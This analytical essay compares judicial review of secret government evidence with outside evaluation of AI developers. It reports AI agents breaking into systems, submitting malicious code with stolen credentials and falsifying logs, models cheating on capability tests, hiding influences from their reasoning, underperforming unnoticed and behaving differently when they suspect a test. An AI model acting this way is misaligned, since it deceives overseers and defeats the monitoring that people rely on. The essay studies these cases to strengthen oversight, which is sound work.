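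The same year, researchers at Anthropic tested how faithfully this text records what led to an answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a planted hint, such as a remark that a professor thought the answer was A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, mentioned it 39% of the time.

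A chain of thought that leaves out a hint the model used can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. The FBI's applications to monitor Carter Page also misled the court mainly through omissions. Anthropic's researchers caught the model's omission because they had planted the hint themselves. An overseer reading a deployed model's reasoning does not know what it has left out.

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* describes a wider set of tests, in which a second model reads the first model's chain of thought and answers a question about its behaviour, such as whether a hint changed the answer. The second model's score is the share of cases it catches when the behaviour occurred, multiplied by the share it clears when the behaviour didn't. A model that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

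By this measure, Astra's chain of thought is a worse source than Sol's. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which the company published on the day of the release, acknowledges that Astra's monitorability had decreased and that the model was less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote less, sometimes almost nothing, and it mostly closed when OpenAI compared chains of thought of the same length. In two kinds of test it did not close. One used health questions that came with a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave what looked like an independent rationale, much as in Anthropic's experiment. (Oddly, Astra's final answers to these questions acknowledged the influence more often than Sol's did.)

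OpenAI also measured whether the models could shape their reasoning text on request, for example by writing it only in lower case. A model that can't control this text probably can't hide anything in it, so a low score is better. Among chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or pieces of words), Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 1.7%. When OpenAI instructed it to, Astra could also underperform in tests without its monitors noticing.

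Astra showed this ability because OpenAI asked for it, so these results do not show that Astra hides its reasoning unprompted. OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra respects restrictions better than Sol does. But an overseer learns less from finding nothing suspicious in Astra's reasoning than from finding nothing suspicious in GPT-5.5's.

Astra's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful results. The growth looks like a side effect of training, though OpenAI has not pinned down the cause. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning text, and quite confident that Astra's new design is not the cause. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), the design still alarmed several safety experts, because other companies might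 copy and extend it until no human could follow a model's reasoning. OpenAI's admission reflects badly on its own product, which is a reason to believe it, but outsiders cannot check the explanation.

Astra can also do much more than earlier models without writing any reasoning. When its chain of thought is empty, there may therefore be no hidden text for anyone to demand, unlike when an agency withholds a file.

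### Good behaviour in a test

A developer can run the same model through ten thousand tests, which a judge cannot do with a witness. But the results are misleading if the model behaves differently when its reasoning identifies the situation as a test.

In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported results from a single training run. The model's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in about 2% of the runs they checked at the start of training and 20.6% at the end. The training aimed to make the model more capable, so the increase was presumably a by-product.

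Apollo later had three days to test Astra and could see its chain of thought on two of them. Astra's reasoning expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one high setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at the highest setting. Apollo could not make the more natural comparison with Sol because it had no access to Sol's chain of thought. Because it had little time and Astra often expressed this awareness, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction.

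How often a model suspects it is being tested matters less than which tests make it suspicious. Suppose that a model would misbehave in 100 of 10,000 tests if it suspected nothing, but always behaves well when it is suspicious. If it is suspicious in a random 41% of the tests, the testers still see about 59 cases of misbehaviour, enough to warn them. If it is suspicious in exactly those 100 tests, they see none, although it was suspicious only 1% of the time. The second pattern is a real danger because testers have to build the temptation to misbehave into a test, and the temptation may be the part that looks artificial. Testers can also count only the suspicion that the model writes down.

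A model that suspects it is being tested can look more dangerous than it is, as well as safer. The UK government's AI Security Institute put Astra through simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked open-source software projects outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly. Astra often considered in its reasoning that the setting might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in the simulation. If it attacks only targets that it has correctly identified as fake, the 60 runs make it look more dangerous than it is. However, the institute noted that models from other companies had wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them.

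### Grades and summaries by other models

Nobody can read everything that AI systems write, so companies use AI models to read it. OpenAI, for example, took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models and had Astra and Sol each continue them from the same point. An AI monitor then graded the results for misbehaviour on a scale from 0 to 4. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, which covers behaviour such as deleting data without approval, while Sol received 73. Astra was also flagged at levels 1 and 2 less often, on 13.62% of tasks compared with 19.46% for Sol.

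This is good evidence that Astra behaves better, but some of the drop may come from the grader missing more of its misbehaviour. OpenAI judged misbehaviour by reading the chain of thought, and its own tests had found Astra's less revealing than Sol's. For the two models to be equally bad at level 3, the grader would have to catch Astra's offences less than half as reliably as Sol's. That seems unlikely, because serious offences usually involve visible actions, and OpenAI found that highly destructive actions could be flagged without any reasoning text. At levels 1 and 2, which include concealed uncertainty and overstated success, a grader only 30% less reliable on Astra would account for the whole improvement.

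The Hugging Face investigators depended on AI summaries even more. Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens, so the investigators had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol search them and write up the findings. The agents produced well over a thousand pages. Wijk and colleagues checked what they could by hand, but found the material hard to interpret and had to defer to the agents on much of it. One agent missed a large amount of data when making an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets.

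Some of the errors favoured the attacking agents. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent-looking description. The model that summarised this episode did not explicitly describe it as malicious and deceptive. A second model, asked to review the summary, suggested that it might have been too harsh because the other agents had approved the action. The investigators found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

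The investigators used Sol to summarise the evidence, although about 5% of the agents in the attack were instances of Sol. This is a little like asking the mechanics' colleagues to summarise an air crash report. The investigators saw no sign that Sol lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

### What the company chooses to show

The same investigation is the best recent example of a company letting outsiders into its files. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI had asked to add, and OpenAI set the period, June 26 to July 13. OpenAI says its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and kept breaking into its own systems after July 13, but the agreement covered neither. It also left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether the attack belonged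 to a wider pattern.

Within those limits, the investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which its staff had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After the investigators wrote that this set was incomplete, OpenAI ran a simple search for any agent that had used the main message board and gave them 1,196 more transcripts, some of them duplicates. In the end they had about 1,300 transcripts, including the unedited chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They revised their report substantially after each return visit. Until the third visit, for instance, they thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project, but it was the name of an agent.

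The investigators had two sets of records, so they could check one against the other. They drew 100 messages from the board at random, looked for the transcript of the agent that had sent each one, and concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. A judge reading an agency's file in private seldom has a second record to check it against. The investigators' check was still imperfect, because OpenAI copied the board on July 20, after agents had gained administrator control of a system that ran it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages but could not rule it out.

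The investigators had to rely on OpenAI's word on some points. They could not search the company's systems themselves or question the model behind about 95% of the attackers. OpenAI had blocked its own researchers from accessing that model too. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no evidence to the contrary.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than a hundred in the private version, citing intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased some of the others. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. They also admit they worried that a critical report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting decisions,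 though they stand by the findings.

They could therefore establish what the agents did, in what order and for what apparent purpose, but not how training had produced agents that would do it. METR has acknowledged that a full investigation, including the causes, could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A commenter on the online forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted the access and editorial independence that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates an American air crash. The criticism is fair, but the families in *Reynolds* waited about half a century for the accident report. Here outsiders were reading raw records within three weeks of the attack, though OpenAI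 had no legal duty to admit them.

A company can also shape what its overseers see by choosing what to measure and who measures it. In February 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its own models, including the risk from AI that automates AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) cites METR's earlier research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from staff surveys like the one Anthropic had used. METR also thought that Anthropic's argument missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. An outsider who doubts such an assessment cannot easily repeat the measurement, because the work is inside the company.

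The same is true of evidence from ordinary use. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists about detecting AI systems that have slipped out of human control. They concluded that public sources can reveal some warning signs, but many of the most informative traces, such as internal usage logs, are private.

### Earlier comparisons

Ashley Deeks, the law professor who had noticed how unusual the secrecy claim over the El Salvador flights was, has come closest to comparing these problems. In her book *The Double Black Box* (2025), she argues that classification already hides national security agencies' decisions from outsiders, and that AI adds a second layer that the officials themselves cannot see through. She summarises the argument in a Just Security article of the same name, noting that courts largely defer to the executive on these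 matters and that Congress lacks staff and expertise.

Deeks also uses the surveillance court as an example in an essay for the Miller Center, a research institute at the University of Virginia. She recalls that intelligence officials misinformed the court because they misunderstood how the National Security Agency's tools worked. She expects such errors to become common once the tools are neural networks, the kind of software behind modern AI. Her prediction is persuasive, because nobody at the agency had understood the whole phone-records system, even though people had designed it.

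Patel (2025) reviewed Deeks's book in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* and was less hopeful about some of the checks Deeks proposes. Deeks suggested that the surveillance court would ask what data an AI system had learned from and how often it erred, but Patel doubted that the court would do so unless Congress required the disclosure. She also doubted that technology companies would restrain the government, and quoted Deeks's own warning that they "could be careless or untruthful" about their training data.

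*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) traces how courts and Congress have struggled since 1887 to review expert agencies whose work they only partly understand. It quotes Justice John Paul Stevens on a technical dispute about pollution: "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." An overseer who cannot follow an AI model's log may be similarly tempted to defer to the model.

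Eric Loomis challenged his prison sentence in Wisconsin because the judge had seen his score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend. Loomis could not examine how the program worked because its maker treated that as a trade secret, but the state's supreme court upheld the sentence in 2016. In *AI in Criminal Justice*, the law professor Rebecca Wexler argues that courts should not recognise a trade secret privilege in criminal cases, because it harms defendants, has no historical basis and is unnecessary to protect the owner.

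Few writers seem to have compared the state secrets privilege directly with the oversight of AI systems. Deeks writes about what the government hides when it uses AI, and Wexler about what companies hide from defendants. An AI developer's files raise both kinds of concern. The reasons OpenAI gave for cutting the Hugging Face report were mostly about intellectual property, and disclosing that carelessly costs the company money. Details of how agents broke into a company's servers are closer to a military secret, because publishing them could help someone attack people outside the dispute.

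## Applying the courts' procedures to the oversight of AI

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, pledged to host independent evaluators. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same and give evaluators the same access as an employee. Later that month, both companies and several others signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which President Trump encouraged them to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

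Most of what a judge does when hearing a secrecy claim has a rough counterpart in AI oversight. But the judge can rely on rules that bind the government, while an AI evaluator mostly relies on a contract with the company she is evaluating.

### Who signs for the gaps

A judge can reject a claim of privilege if the wrong official made it. No such rule covers AI developers, but something like a formal claim has begun to appear.

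METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published that November, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and according to METR it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, publicly defended the redactions. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would give other developers a roadmap for going faster.

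McCandlish, a senior person, put his name to the decision to withhold material and gave reasons. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Judge Edwards asked the government for much the same in *Ellsberg*. But McCandlish did not give his reasons under oath, and nobody had the power to overrule him.

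OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo Research includes something closer to a declaration. Apollo may not publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz 2026), Apollo can say so if OpenAI declines to attest. The arrangement usefully makes refusals visible, but it also gives OpenAI control over its own witnesses. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitor had been off for a week, Apollo would need OpenAI's agreement or separate proof to publish that, whereas a witness's deposition goes into a court's record whether or not his employer agrees.

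Nobody can make an AI agent answerable in this way. The nearest substitute is an engineer who certifies that the agent's log is complete and explains how she knows. Like the department head, she would have to rely on other people, or on software, for most of what she signs.

### Reading the originals

A company's own account of its safety works much like a government declaration. OpenAI has proposed writing safety cases for its training runs. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose. The company still chooses the evidence, but an outsider can test each claim separately. Apollo's assessment, which OpenAI says will complement its safety cases, tests four claims about "subversion", meaning that a model covertly works against its developers:

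- Training did not reward subversion.
- Demanding tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during use inside the company.
- Their reasoning would give it away if they did.

Apollo could refute the third claim with a single log entry, if it received the right log.

An incident from August 2026 shows what reading the originals can add. In a public report that month, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though not yet twofold. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic was less certain in the private version that METR read. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public statement reported the central estimate fairly, but a reader would have assumed a comfortable margin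 below two when there was hardly any.

METR has also disagreed with a company after reading its private evidence. METR (2026) wrote in May that part of an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions.

METR's access has grown since October. Six of its employees have company hardware, office space and access to roughly the same systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They still have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risk, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing what they cover.

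OpenAI announced its own programme on November 16. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo's six people will stay for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. Critics quickly pointed out that this was not what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for such programmes, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff,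 and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

The limits on talking to staff seem the most serious. Rahinah Ibrahim's lawyers found the error on her watchlist form only by questioning the man who had filled it in. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom believe they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes their account and says they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, CNBC reported. Even if OpenAI is right, the remaining staff may now hesitate to tell an assessor something awkward.

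### Sampling, and testing the reader

A judge who samples a secret file can learn what most of it is like but will probably miss a single important document. An overseer who samples an AI's logs has the same problem, and someone else may have chosen which logs she can sample. METR's first assessment at OpenAI will sample saved copies of a model, records of its attempts at tasks, and monitoring reports, all from the company's largest reinforcement learning run. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but the agreement determines which run it examines.

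An overseer of an AI model can produce more evidence, while a judge can only read more of a fixed file. If the model misbehaves in one run out of 10,000, the overseer needs about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it misbehave at least once, which is expensive but possible. The extra runs help only if the model behaves in them as it does in ordinary use, and Apollo's experience with Astra suggests that it may not.

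A person overseeing an AI model can also estimate how much misbehaviour her monitor misses. Suppose she hides 100 known examples of misbehaviour in the logs and an AI monitor catches 60. If the monitor also flags 30 real cases, she can estimate that there are about 50 real cases and that it missed 20. This assumes that real misbehaviour is as easy to spot as the planted kind, which is doubtful if the model tries to hide it. People can look for misbehaviour that is harder to spot by attacking the monitor directly. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks doing this to OpenAI's internal monitoring system, and METR reported in October that they found new vulnerabilities. A judge has no comparable way to learn how many helpful documents she overlooks.

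### Who loses when the evidence is missing

When a model cheats on a test, the overseer doesn't get the evidence she wanted and has to decide what to assume instead. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. When METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

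An invented example shows why it matters how the overseer counts runs with cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a skilled person 40 hours. It solves four honestly, fails two and cheats on four. If cheating counts as failure, the model has solved four out of ten, or 40%, so its time horizon is below 40 hours. If the overseer drops the runs with cheating, it has solved four out of six, or 67%, and if those runs count as successes, it has solved eight out of ten, or 80%. Under either of these rules, its time horizon is above 40 hours. METR's three results for Sol differed far more than the results in this example.

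| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval | Nearest rule in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | None: the missing evidence helps the side that wants clearance |
| Dropped | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | State secrets privilege: the evidence disappears and the case continues |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range that METR trusts | Adverse inference |

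METR has a good reason to count cheating as failure, since a stolen answer does not show that the model could have done the work. In a safety review, however, this rule is lenient, because a lower score makes the model look less dangerous. An overseer who drew an adverse inference against the developer would assume that Sol could have done the tasks honestly. This would give her a figure of more than 270 hours, which METR does not regard as a reliable measurement.

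Dropping the runs left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. The resulting interval spans from less than two working days to more than five working years. When evidence is this vague, whoever has the burden of proof loses. The release goes ahead if an overseer must show that the model is dangerous in order to stop it, but not if the developer must show that the model is safe. Similarly, the war protesters in *Halkin* lost because they could not prove their case without the secret files.

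In criminal cases, the government must offer an adequate substitute for a secret or give something up. That rule would suit AI better than any of these. A developer whose model cheats could pay for the evaluator to close the loopholes and run the tasks again, or offer other evidence on the same question. If it did neither, the overseer would assume the worst. Repairing long tasks is slow, and the model might find another loophole. But the rule would give the developer a reason to help, which it lacks if cheating only lowers the score.

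METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, so it in effect accepted a substitute, which consisted of other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded from these that Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models on software and research tasks. It therefore did not think that Sol could fully automate AI research or met the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. This conclusion is plausible, but OpenAI supplied part of the substitute. The trend is also a poor guide to a model that breaks it, which is the kind of model the test should detect.

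A run in which a model cheated is also evidence. The attack on Hugging Face a month later was apparently another attempt to get around a test. Few of the attackers ran on Sol, so METR had not predicted the attack, but it had described the same kind of behaviour.

### Finding an independent opponent

British courts give secret evidence to a special advocate, who argues against the government on behalf of the person not allowed to see it. The outside evaluators of AI come closest to this role, acting for the public. AI developers choose them, which experts told Reuters casts doubt on their independence. But British law officers also appoint the special advocates, who have criticised the government for years, so evaluators chosen by developers can still be independent.

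Evaluators' financial ties to developers may matter more. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic will pay for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess. Goodfire will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thought its role looked a lot like contract work. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it does not give the public someone to challenge the company on its behalf.

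METR now has a broader right to publish than it had for its June evaluation of Sol, when OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR changed no conclusions because of their review, but OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". OpenAI's agreement with Apollo improves on those terms by barring the company from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

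Special advocates also cannot consult their clients once they have read the secret file, and evaluators face a similar restriction. METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain. Other scientists might have helped to choose between these interpretations, but they could not see the evidence. Ajeya Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, had warned about this in September. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argued that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might escape human control, and that the field cannot develop standards if everyone must rely on opaque judgement.

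Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the opposing reason. Some safety information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the company gives evaluators deep access and lets them share evidence and conclusions. Both sides could be right about different pieces of evidence. The European court's compromise of disclosing the gist might work here. An evaluator could describe the kind of evidence she saw in enough detail for other experts to dispute her reading of it. METR's table of what it could and could not discuss is a start.

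### Records that the developer does not control

MI5 falsely told the courts it had never confirmed that X was its agent. This came to light because a BBC journalist had his own recording of an officer doing so. An overseer of AI also needs independent records, and the 2026 arrangements provide few.

| Arrangement | What an outsider can see | What she can see if the developer objects |
|---|---|---|
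| METR at Anthropic | The systems open to Anthropic's risk assessment teams, with exceptions | METR's conclusions about risk, without the redacted evidence |
| OpenAI's assessors | Selected models, data, documents and staff | Apollo's unfavourable findings, without confidential evidence |
| OpenAI's safety cases | The company's own argument | Nothing |
| White House accord | Whatever the company and its auditor agree on | Nothing |
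| A lawsuit | Documents and testimony that a judge orders | The same, apart from privileged evidence |
| Chips that report their use (proposed) | How much computing a developer uses, and where | The same, if nobody can tamper with the chips |

Illinois has gone further than the accord by passing a law on audits. A statute can require an audit that a company would rather avoid, but its value depends on who picks the auditor and what the auditor may read. Disputes over the voluntary programmes have mostly been about those two points.

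A lawsuit may give access to more files than any of the promises. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. In a civil suit the state can demand documents and question employees under oath, without being limited to staff OpenAI has approved. OpenAI cannot claim the state secrets privilege. It can ask the judge to protect its trade secrets, but judges usually do that by limiting who may read them. The federal government could still intervene to claim the privilege, as it did in the Greek shipowner's defamation suit, if the evidence involved military or intelligence work.

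*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) describes chips that could report how much computing a training run used, how many chips worked together, and where they were. These reports would be a little like the public flight data in the El Salvador case, which showed the plaintiffs when the planes had moved while the government refused to tell them. With such reports, a developer who promised to pause a large training run would find it hard to cheat. But these are proposals from a workshop, and the chips would have to resist tampering, possibly by governments, without leaking their owners' secrets. The reports would not show what a model did with the computing, so they could confirm a pause but not that a log was honest.

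Cloud companies see some of the traffic between AI agents and the models that run them. Bollinger and colleagues consider this traffic the most reliable place to detect an agent operating where it should not, but the cloud companies are not the ones now watching for such agents. As witnesses, they would have no stake in the agent's reputation, though some own or finance AI developers.

### How an AI system differs from a witness

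An overseer can do things to an AI system that no court could do to a witness. She can question a thousand copies of it separately, without showing any of them the others' answers. She can change one detail of a situation and run it again, as Anthropic's researchers did when they planted hints. Goodfire's researchers will study the internals of OpenAI's models, which may reveal what a written answer leaves out. An overseer can also store the log where the agent cannot reach it, which is worth doing early because some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified their records. In October, METR urged developers to treat their logging tools as critical to security.

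These advantages are limited because copies of a model share the same faults. Agreement among a thousand copies therefore doesn't corroborate a claim, just as several officials repeating one mistaken memo don't corroborate it.

The volume of records also makes AI harder to oversee. A judge can read an accident report in an evening, but the Hugging Face investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' work was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Agents also work so fast that one may finish a harmful task before anyone has opened the log.

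Bollinger and colleagues found that as agents prove useful, their operators review the work less critically and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to give up. The courts adopted the presumption of regularity as a rule with stated exceptions. An overseer can fall into the same presumption out of habit, without noticing that she allows no exceptions.

The biggest difference between an AI system and a human witness is that the AI has not sworn an oath and has no career to lose. The threat of a perjury charge deters a witness because he expects to suffer for lying. A developer can retrain a model that lied, but the retraining may teach it to hide its lies rather than stop lying. In its review of Sol, METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse behaviour. METR added that it might worry more about a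 later model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to evade the monitors. Astra misbehaved less than Sol and revealed less in its reasoning. Better training could explain why it misbehaved less, and OpenAI's tests of Astra support that explanation, but they don't rule out the possibility that Astra learned to evade the monitors.

### Whose secret is it?

The state secrets privilege belongs to the government, so a witness who knows a secret cannot claim the privilege. The same principle applies to most cases in which an AI system should withhold information. A model should not show one customer's medical records to another, explain how to make a weapon, or reveal its instructions to an intruder posing as its overseer. Here the model protects someone else's interest, and a person with the right authority can review the reasons for the refusal. None of these cases gives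 the model a reason to conceal its own actions from the people responsible for it. If a developer instructs a model to keep something from an outside evaluator, the claim of secrecy belongs to the developer, who should have to make it openly.

A stronger argument for shielding the model's own words is that if developers penalise every sign of bad intent in the chain of thought, a model may stop writing the signs and keep the behaviour. For this reason, METR praised OpenAI for not training against Sol's chain of thought. The Air Force made a similar argument for keeping its accident reports private. But developers can avoid this problem without secrecy. Overseers can read the reasoning without using it in training, just as a court can compel a witness to talk once prosecutors may no longer use his words against him.

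If AI systems turn out to have interests that matter morally, they might have some claim to privacy, but it would probably not cover records of their work. Similarly, a pilot's right to refuse to incriminate himself does not let him withhold the aircraft's logbook from investigators.

Developers have better claims to withhold customers' private data, advice from lawyers, and details that would help an attacker. Commercial secrets are harder to judge. Attorney General Holder's policy barred the government from using the state secrets privilege to restrain competition, and much of what Anthropic redacted would have helped its competitors. McCandlish replied that helping them go faster would increase the danger to everyone. He may be correct, but the argument also suits Anthropic, which is preparing to sell its shares to the public.

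Only someone who has read the redacted passages can judge how much of the reason for a redaction is safety and how much is profit. In October 2025, METR read the unredacted version of an Anthropic report on sabotage by AI and found the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked (METR 2025). In 2026 it did the same kind of review for a later model, using stated criteria that included the scope of each redaction and the public reason for it (METR 2026). METR can say that it disagrees with a redaction, but unlike a judge who disagrees with the government's reasons, it cannot order disclosure.
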